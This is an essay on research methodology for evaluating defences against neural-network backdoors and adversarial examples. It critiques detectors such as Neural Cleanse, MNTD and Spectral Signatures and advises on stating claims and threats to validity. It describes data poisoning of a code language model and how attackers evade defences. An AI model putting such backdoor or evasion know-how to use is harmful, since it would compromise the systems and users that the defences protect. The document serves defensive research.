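Using the original developers' code makes implementation errors less likely, but the settings may still be unsuitable. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) based their tests of three backdoor detectors on the released code. They used simple attacks within each detector's threat model and varied the task, architecture, dataset and training settings.

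For Neural Cleanse, they proved one of the limits mathematically. The detector calculates an anomaly index from $L$, the sizes of the smallest triggers it finds for each class:

$$\text{AI}=\frac{|\min(L)-\operatorname{med}(L)|}{1.4826\times\operatorname{med}\big(|L-\operatorname{med}(L)|\big)}$$

Here $\operatorname{med}$ is the median, and an index above 2 indicates a backdoor. With two classes, the median lies halfway between the two sizes, so both are the same distance from it. The distances cancel and the index is always $1/1.4826$, or 0.67, with or without a backdoor. Lowering the threshold below 0.67 would flag every model with two unequal sizes. This limit follows from the formula, so it is not the result of a faulty port or bad luck.

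The evidence on large networks is less conclusive. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored network for each combination of four architectures and two datasets. The backdoors succeeded more than 99% of the time, but Neural Cleanse classified both networks correctly in only one of the eight combinations. It flagged both as backdoored in two and passed both as clean in the other five. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. But they report no attempt to retune the trigger search and trained only one pair per combination, so unsuitable settings or chance could account for some of the errors.

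The second detector, ABS, looks for one or a few neurons that can activate the backdoor on their own. At an 11% poisoning rate, ABS missed the backdoors, although the attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. Qiu and colleagues suggest that lighter poisoning spreads the backdoor over many neurons. In a separate test, they spread it deliberately by allowing only small changes to a clean network's weights, and ABS failed even with half of the training data poisoned. This supports their explanation that ABS fails because it assumes a few neurons can activate the backdoor.

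The third detector, MNTD, is a classifier trained to recognise backdoored networks from thousands of small example networks. Qiu and colleagues measured it by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen backdoored network higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

In MNTD's original code, the clean and backdoored test networks all trained for four epochs. When Qiu and colleagues trained only the clean ones for eight, AUC on one CIFAR-10 test fell from 96% to 50%. On larger networks, AUC was 43.2% when both groups trained for 50 epochs and 13.3% when the clean networks trained for 100, so MNTD usually rated the clean networks as more likely to be backdoored. MNTD seems to respond partly to how thoroughly a network has been trained.

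The released code also set MNTD's detection threshold using the test networks' scores, which a defender inspecting one network wouldn't have. With a threshold set using the training networks instead, accuracy was about 50%.

These results show that MNTD can fail as released, but they don't settle whether the idea works. Qiu and colleagues did not change how MNTD itself was trained. Learning from fully trained networks might help, but it would take a long time, as even the 4,096 partly trained networks for CIFAR-10 took 14 hours.

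### Moving Spectral Signatures from images to code

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the usual settings of Spectral Signatures, an image defence, suit language models that process program code. The defence looks for poisoned training examples in a network's internal representations. It subtracts the average representation from each one and finds the directions in which they vary most. The examples farthest from the average along those directions receive the highest outlier scores. The defender removes these examples and retrains the model.

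Earlier work on code models usually used ten directions and removed 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker had poisoned. A defender wouldn't normally know how many examples were poisoned, so even this default depends on knowing something about the attack.

Le and colleagues used a model that summarises Python functions. The backdoor made it describe any function containing the trigger as safely loaded from disk. They tested three types of trigger: a fixed trigger always inserts the same useless code or name, a grammatical trigger generates varying pieces of useless code, and an adaptive trigger depends on the surrounding program. Without a defence, each trigger worked 100% of the time at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

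They tried every combination of seven values for the number of directions, two models for computing representations and two removal percentages, which gives 28 configurations. Testing these in nine attack scenarios took 252 runs and 1,260 GPU hours. At a 1% poisoning rate, the usual setting already reduced attack success to zero for all three triggers. The table gives attack success after the defence at the higher rates.

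| Trigger and poisoning rate | Usual setting | Best of 28 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed, 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammatical, 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Grammatical, 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive, 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive, 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

With the grammatical trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, the defence looks useless in its usual setting, but another setting nearly stops the attack, so the failure is mainly a problem of configuration. At a 10% poisoning rate, even the best setting fails, which is good evidence of a limit within these 28 configurations.

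Le and colleagues report an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points over the six scenarios in which they judged the usual setting suboptimal. In one of those six, attack success was zero with both settings. Over all nine scenarios, the average improvement is about 28 points.

They chose each best setting by its measured attack success, so the table shows that good settings exist but not that a defender could find them. They also propose a measure that takes less computation, the share of the remaining examples that are clean. Its rank correlation with the defence's success was 0.76, compared with 0.31 for the usual measure, the share of poisoned examples removed. But a defender can't calculate either measure without knowing which examples are poisoned.

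The best settings may also have done well partly by chance, because 252 runs allow only one run per combination. If the backdoor failed to survive retraining in 5% of runs, whatever the setting, the probability that at least one of 28 runs would show a low attack success rate would be $1-0.95^{28}$, or 76%. Repeating the best settings with new seeds would show how much of the improvement was luck.

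Le and colleagues recommend using more directions when the poisoning rate is low and fewer when it is high. At a 1% rate, attack success averaged 10.8% with ten or more directions and 97.8% with fewer. At 5% and 10%, using fewer directions lowered average attack success by only 6.4 and 1.5 points, and the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the evidence for using fewer directions at high rates is weak.

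### A diagnostic sequence

Evaluators can separate the possible causes of a failure by checking them in order.

1. **Test the attack without the defence.** In the new setting, the undefended network should have normal clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. If it doesn't, fix the attack or the training first. Ordinary training settings can matter as much as the attacker's. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025), which concerns models that many participants train together, finds no consensus on the settings for honest participants and asks whether these settings affect resistance to backdoors.
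2. **Reproduce the original result.** Check that the port matches the published figure in its original setting. If the port fails there too, it can't show whether the method generalises.
3. **Retune under a fixed budget.** Run the default values in the new setting first and keep the result. Then search a published range of settings, with the same number of trials for every defence and no access to the real trigger.
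4. **Repeat over seeds.** Choose the setting on one group of runs and measure it on new ones. Train the poisoned network again each time as well.
5. **Infer a limit only if the failure remains.** State which settings the search covered. The inference is stronger if the defence also fails at the setting with the lowest measured attack success, or if an experiment shows which assumption broke.

Running the defence on a clean network with the same training schedule is a useful extra control. If the defence lowers that network's accuracy by ten points, the drop doesn't depend on a backdoor.

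A result from Xu and colleagues shows why evaluators shouldn't skip the early steps. Fine-tuning removed BadNets in all eleven runs in BackdoorBench, but in only one of eight runs in the researchers' own code with the same fine-tuning settings. The two setups also differed in architecture and poisoning rate, so the result can't show that fine-tuning is limited on the second architecture.

### A worked case: 5%, 80% and 12%

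Suppose a backdoor succeeds 98% of the time on an undefended network in the original setting and 96% in a new one. The defence reduces attack success to 5% in the original setting but, with default values, only to 80% in the new one. After 20 tuning trials, attack success in the new setting falls to 12%.

| Result | Conclusion it allows | Conclusion it doesn't allow |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, original setting | The port works there, if 5% matches the published result | The defence works in the new setting |
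| 80%, new setting with defaults | Users who keep the defaults get little protection there | The underlying method fails there |
| 12%, new setting after tuning | At least one setting can make the defence work there | Every defender could find that setting |

The difference between 80% and 12% shows that the default values caused most of the failure, provided that the 12% holds up in new runs. It would hold up if five new seeds gave 10%, 15%, 9%, 14% and 12%. If they instead gave 12%, 71%, 8%, 66% and 23%, the average would be 36%, which would mean the first result was far too favourable.

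How the evaluator chose the setting also affects what a defender can expect. If the evaluator chose it using a practice attack, a defender with the same data and computing time could do the same. If the evaluator tried 20 settings against the real trigger and kept the best, the 12% shows what is possible but not what a defender would achieve. Either way, the result is useful only if tuning preserved clean accuracy.

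If tuning had lowered attack success only to 76%, the most likely explanation would be that the method is limited, though only for the settings searched. A larger search could still find a setting that works.

The remaining difference between 5% and 12% may be due to chance or to a somewhat weaker defence, and repeated runs in both settings would help to tell which. The 12% is also not enough to show that this defence is better than a rival that scores 30% with its default values, because the rival had one trial and this defence had 21.

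## How far the conclusion may reach

After ruling out a faulty port, a weak attack and unsuitable settings, researchers still have to decide how broadly to state the result. The claim usually appears in the abstract and its limits many pages later, in a section called "Threats to validity" or "Limitations", and the two don't always match.

### Four threats statements

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) introduced the pruning defence from the running example. Its threats section is one paragraph long and gives only one limit. All the networks tested were convolutional and used ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, so Liu and colleagues could not be sure that the defence applies to every deep network. This limit is specific, and it matters because the defence looks for neurons that output zero on clean data. But they don't say whether they expect worse results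 on other architectures, or how much worse.

The paragraph also leaves out the choice of attacks, which soon proved important. Veldanda and Garg later defeated fine-pruning with the same sunglasses trigger by changing the hyperparameters used to train the backdoor. Liu and colleagues had come close to predicting this elsewhere in their paper. They built an attack that defeats pruning alone by putting clean and backdoor behaviour into the same neurons, and they acknowledged that an attacker might find starting weights from which a backdoor survives fine-tuning.

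In the abstract, Liu and colleagues claim "the first effective defenses against backdoor attacks on DNNs" and report that attack success fell to 0% in some cases. It fell from 100% to 0% for faces and from 77% to 2% for speech, but only from 99% to 29% for traffic signs. They point out that the traffic-sign attack is easier, because any wrong label counts as a success. Even so, by their formula, the repaired network recognises 87% of ordinary signs but only about 62% of signs with the trigger, a Post-it note. The abstract omits both this result and the restriction to one type of network.

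*Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a detector called A²D, which attacks every incoming image and counts the steps until the label changes. Most adversarial examples lie just across a decision boundary, so a second attack changes their label quickly. A²D therefore rejects images whose label changes in too few steps.

Zhao and colleagues' threats section covers the datasets and models, the rival detectors, the attacks that their detector A²D uses, and the assumption that the adversary doesn't know about the detector. They indicate the direction of error for two of these, but not its likely size. They ran the rivals with the inventors' code and parameters, which may have put A²D at a disadvantage, so its true lead could be larger. Assuming an unaware adversary has the opposite effect because, as they acknowledge, an attacker who learns about the detector could use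 a more threatening, adaptive attack. They test such attackers in a separate section.

The abstract reports a 0% success rate for adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. That figure comes from those tests, but the abstract leaves out two conditions. The network had also undergone adversarial training, and success fell from 72% to 0% with the attack's confidence parameter at zero, where the attacker makes no effort to evade the detector. At higher values, which push images farther past the boundary, success was still low, at or below 3%. However, Zhao and colleagues did not run the most direct adaptive attack, which would include the detector's step count in the loss. They considered it infeasible, partly because the step count has no gradient. Attackers have often worked around missing gradients, so the lack of one is a weak reason to skip the test. The abstract also omits false alarms, although the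 detector's threshold in the main tests rejects about 10% of ordinary images.

Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, compared defences that add random noise to the image, to the network's weights, or to both. Much of their threats section is reassurance. For example, they call their results "quite robust" because the dataset is large and well known. The one gap they concede is that all six of their attacks use gradients, and other kinds might succeed. The defences may therefore look stronger than they are, but they don't estimate by how much.

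More serious problems appear only in other sections. The inventors of two of the defences published no code and wrote only that the defences add noise to layers. Potdevin and colleagues guessed that this meant adding noise to the weights, partly because that was easy to implement. They explain this guess when describing the defences but leave it out of the threats section. Their main finding was that adding noise to the image alone worked best. Adding noise to the image required no guess, but its advantage over the version that also adds noise to layers may depend on the guess about weights.

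Like DeepSec, Potdevin and colleagues computed every adversarial example on the undefended network and replayed it against the defences, which makes the defences look stronger than they are. Their abstract is more informative than most because it gives the dataset, the number of attacks and the attacker's access. But its "white-box" attacker knows only the undefended network, and the abstract doesn't mention that all the tests used one architecture, VGG19.

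Under the standard heading of internal validity, Le and colleagues, who tested Spectral Signatures on code models, report that they used the official repositories of their two language models and that two authors independently reviewed their code for the defence. They conclude that the threat is minimal. Using the official repositories reduces the risk of errors in the models, but they implemented the defence themselves. They don't report reproducing a published result, which would be a stronger check than a code review.

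According to the paper's discussion of external validity, the main results cover only two models, three attacks and one task, summarising Python code, and the conclusions may not carry over to a task such as generating Java. The discussion does not indicate whether results there would be better or worse. Another result in the paper suggests that attacks may succeed more often outside the main experiment. At a 1% poisoning rate, the usual settings stopped all three triggers in that experiment, but on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, the same attacks succeeded 25%, 100% and 100% of the time.

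The paper doesn't discuss sample size either. Two of its main results, 98.25% and 28.07%, would fit 56 and 16 out of 57 triggered functions, or the same proportions of a multiple of 57. If the sample was only 57, the sampling error on the 28.07% is about 12 percentage points either way.

In their abstract, Le and colleagues write about code models in general and mention none of these limits. However, their central claim, that the usual settings are often suboptimal, needs less coverage than a claim that a defence works. A few counterexamples are enough to show that the settings are not always best. Only the claim that this happens often depends on which scenarios they chose.

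### Criticism of threats sections and the case for keeping them

Software-engineering researchers have studied threats-to-validity sections more closely than machine-learning researchers have. *Threats to Validity in Software Engineering* (Lago, Runeson and colleagues, 2024) examined 91 papers that won awards at a leading conference between 2014 and 2023. Only 20 discussed in depth the threats specific to their own study. Another 51 mainly listed threats that apply to any study of the same type, and 20 discussed none. It concludes that most researchers treat threats as "an enforced afterthought". The count of papers with no discussion is more reliable than the split between shallow and in-depth discussion, because that split is partly a matter of judgement and each of the four researchers classified a different quarter of the papers.

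A section with the right heading may still have irrelevant content. Sjøberg and Bergersen (2023), in *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity*, divided the construct-validity passages of 83 articles into segments and found that three-fifths of the segments were not about construct validity. Verdecchia, Engström and colleagues (2023) complain of "laundry lists" of threats that have little connection to the study.

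Some critics would discuss threats to validity outside a dedicated section. *Standards of Validity and the Validity of Standards in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2018) argues that a clear method section already shows the threats, and that researchers use guidelines meant for planning a study as a checklist afterwards. Robillard (2015), in a blog post, found that 54 of 95 papers at one conference had a titled threats section. He asks why the threats must be grouped together when researchers could discuss the weakness of each decision alongside it.

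The study of randomised defences shows both the merit and the drawback of this idea. Potdevin and colleagues explained their guess where they made it, but a reader who checked the threats section to see how far to trust the comparison would not have found the explanation there.

A separate section also helps readers compare the threats and see which matter most. *Notes On Writing Effective Empirical Software Engineering Papers* (2025) advises researchers to include the threats they could not remove and to say how likely each is to affect the results. It also distinguishes limitations, which are usually deliberate restrictions of scope, from threats, which are problems that researchers can't fully remove. In a defence study, testing only image classifiers is a limitation, while an adaptive attack that may be too weak is a threat.

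Wyrich and Apel (2024), in *Evidence Tetris in the Pixelated World of Validity Threats*, want researchers to use evidence to decide which threats deserve the most attention. Research on defences offers plenty of such evidence. For example, Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 defences they examined, so the strength of the attack usually deserves more space than a remote risk such as a few mislabelled test images. A short section that ranks threats by their likely effect is worth keeping, even if the details stay in the method section.

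### Constraints on generality

A list of threats shows where a result might fail, but often not where the researchers expect it to hold. Psychologists have a similar problem when they test a few dozen students and draw conclusions about people in general. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, note that few psychology papers identify the population they are about, and even fewer justify treating the sample as representative. This leaves readers to assume the broadest possible population. Simons and colleagues propose that every empirical paper include a statement that identifies and justifies its target population.

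FORRT's *Constraints on Generality (COG)* defines any condition that a COG statement leaves out as irrelevant to whether the effect will recur. If a defence paper's statement specifies the architecture and dataset but not the number of clean images, it implies that this number doesn't matter, so a failure with 100 clean images counts against the claim.

A statement for the pruning defence could read:

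> We expect pruning to stop fixed patch triggers on residual networks that their owners train from scratch on small photographs, with at least 250 clean images per class. Pruning relies on neurons that respond to the trigger and stay inactive on clean images, and we found such neurons in all five networks we trained. We expect pruning to fail when the same neurons respond to both the trigger and clean images.

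In its *guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section*, SPSP similarly asks authors for empirical or theoretical reasons to expect a result to vary. The last sentence of the example gives such a reason by naming the condition under which pruning should fail.

Writing the constraints down in advance also helps settle later disputes. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) argues that researchers often can't agree afterwards whether a new study repeated the original, because they can interpret differences in procedure either way. A blog post on *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences* complains that authors bring up the conditions on their claims only after someone fails to replicate them. Similarly, after Carlini broke the first release of Sabre, its inventors said that rounding had always been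 part of the defence.

Researchers could protect themselves from being proved wrong by naming a population so narrow that nobody will ever test it, but reviewers can see this and judge whether the result is worth publishing. An honest guess at the population is more useful, even if it turns out wrong, because it gives the next team a specific prediction to test.

### What four successes out of four show

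Naming a population is easy, but a handful of tests says little about it. Suppose a public library contains 500 architectures for classifying images. A researcher draws four at random, and the defence works on all of them. If the defence fails on a share $p$ of the library, the chance of seeing four successes is approximately $(1-p)^4$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

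$$(1-p)^4=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/4}\approx 0.53$$

The result is therefore compatible with a defence that fails on about half of the architectures. If it failed on exactly half, a researcher who tested four would still see four successes about once in 16 attempts. Testing more architectures narrows the range of compatible failure rates, but slowly.

| Architectures drawn, all successful | 95% upper bound on the share where the defence fails |
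|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A single failure weakens the evidence considerably. With three successes out of four, the upper bound is about 75%.

These bounds assume random draws, but researchers usually choose architectures that are popular, already supported by their code, or used to develop the defence. Suppose the defence works on all 250 residual networks in the library and fails on the other 250 architectures. Four random draws would all succeed only about 6% of the time, but a researcher who picks four residual networks will always get four successes. If architectures in the same family always give the same result, these four tests provide no more evidence than one, and the upper bound would be 95% even if the family were drawn at random.

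Leaving out failures has a similar effect. If a defence works on half of all architectures and a team tries eight at random, the chance that at least four succeed is 64%. If the team then reported only four successes, the defence would appear to work on every architecture tested.

A defender needs to know whether a successful attack exists within the threat model and how hard it is to find. Even if the tested attacks were a random sample, the calculation would only bound the share of attacks that succeed. If 59 randomly drawn attacks all fail, up to 5% of the attacks in the collection may still succeed, and an attacker needs only one of them.

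Whether the calculation applies to architectures also depends on who chooses them. In the threat model of Liu and colleagues, the user specifies the architecture and the attacker controls only the training, so it makes sense to sample at random from the architectures users choose. If the user downloads a finished model from a stranger, the attacker may choose the architecture as well and will prefer one on which the defence fails.

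### Four grades of claim

A claim can therefore be broader or narrower, and each increase in breadth needs a different kind of evidence. The examples again use the pruning defence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The result held in the settings tested | Pruning cut the success of one patch attack to 6% on a residual network and CIFAR-10 | A verified implementation, a working attack, repeated runs and a report of every setting tried |
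| It should hold in similar settings, for a stated reason | Pruning will stop other fixed patches on residual networks, because the neurons that respond to them stay inactive on clean images | The evidence above, an experiment that tests the reason, and tests in settings where the reason might fail |
| It should hold across a named population | Pruning stops this attack on at least 90% of the architectures in a public library | A random sample from the library that counts failures and unfinished runs, such as 29 successes out of 29 |
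| It holds against any attacker in the threat model | No attacker who alters up to 5% of the training data can plant a backdoor that survives pruning | A proof or, for a provisional claim, unsuccessful attempts by capable people who know the defence |

The third claim extends the result to more architectures or datasets, and the fourth extends it to more attacks. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a certificate can prove that one network resists every small change to a particular image, but that proof doesn't cover other networks.

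Zhao and colleagues give a good example of evidence for the second grade. They expected A²D to work because adversarial examples are less robust than ordinary images, and they measured this difference with a robustness score. On MNIST, ordinary digits scored about 139 times higher than images attacked with BIM, and one version of A²D ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than an ordinary one more than 99.9% of the time. On CIFAR-10 with FGSM, ordinary images scored only 1.4 times higher, and the same version ranked the two correctly 71% of the time.

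The robustness gap therefore gives some indication of where A²D will perform poorly. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the poor result on CIFAR-10 is due to the network, which had a clean accuracy of only 80.3%. Anyone applying A²D to a new network could measure the gap first, but a handful of comparisons can't show how reliably it predicts success.

Liu and colleagues also propose inactive neurons as an explanation and test it with an attack designed to defeat pruning. This evidence supports a claim of the first grade and part of a claim of the second. The phrase "effective defenses against backdoor attacks", without a stated attack or architecture, sounds closer to a claim of the fourth.

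### Rewriting a claim and a threats paragraph

Suppose a team re-evaluates the pruning defence and writes in its abstract:

> Pruning removes backdoors from deep neural networks with almost no loss of accuracy.

A reader can't tell which backdoors or networks the team tested. With invented figures based on the running example, a better version would be:

> On a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, pruning and fine-tuning with 2,500 clean images cut the success rate of a white-square backdoor from 98% to 6%, averaged over five runs. Clean accuracy fell from 94% to 92%. Attacks still succeeded 38% of the time on a vision transformer and 71% of the time with a faint whole-image trigger. Our smaller batch size raised the 6% figure by about one point. We did not test attackers who adapt to pruning, and they would probably succeed more often. An average success rate above 15% over five new runs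 with the residual network and white-square trigger would refute our main claim.

The new version is much longer, but a team short of space could move the batch size to the threats section. The transformer and faint-trigger results should stay in the abstract, because without them readers would expect the 6% to apply more widely than it does.

The same team's threats section might originally say:

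> Our code may contain bugs, but we reviewed it carefully and believe this threat is minimal. Our results may not generalise to other attacks, models and datasets. We used popular benchmarks to reduce this threat and leave further tests to future work.

Almost any defence paper could print this paragraph unchanged. A specific version would be:

We tested two triggers, two architectures and two datasets, but in only five settings, and each of the last four differed from the first in one factor. We therefore can't say how pruning works on a transformer trained on traffic signs. In the original setting, our port gave an attack success rate of 6%, compared with the published 5%. We used a batch size of 64 instead of 128, which makes the defence look slightly worse, since three runs with 128 averaged one percentage point lower. Our attacker did not know about pruning, which makes the defence look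 better, possibly by tens of percentage points. We expect pruning to stop other fixed patches on residual networks because the neurons that respond to them stay inactive on clean images. If pruning removes those neurons and such a patch still succeeds more than 15% of the time over five runs, our explanation is wrong.

The estimate of "tens of points" is rough, but readers can see from it that the missing adaptive attack matters far more than the batch size. The team should choose the 15% limit before the final runs, because afterwards it can always pick a limit that its results satisfy.
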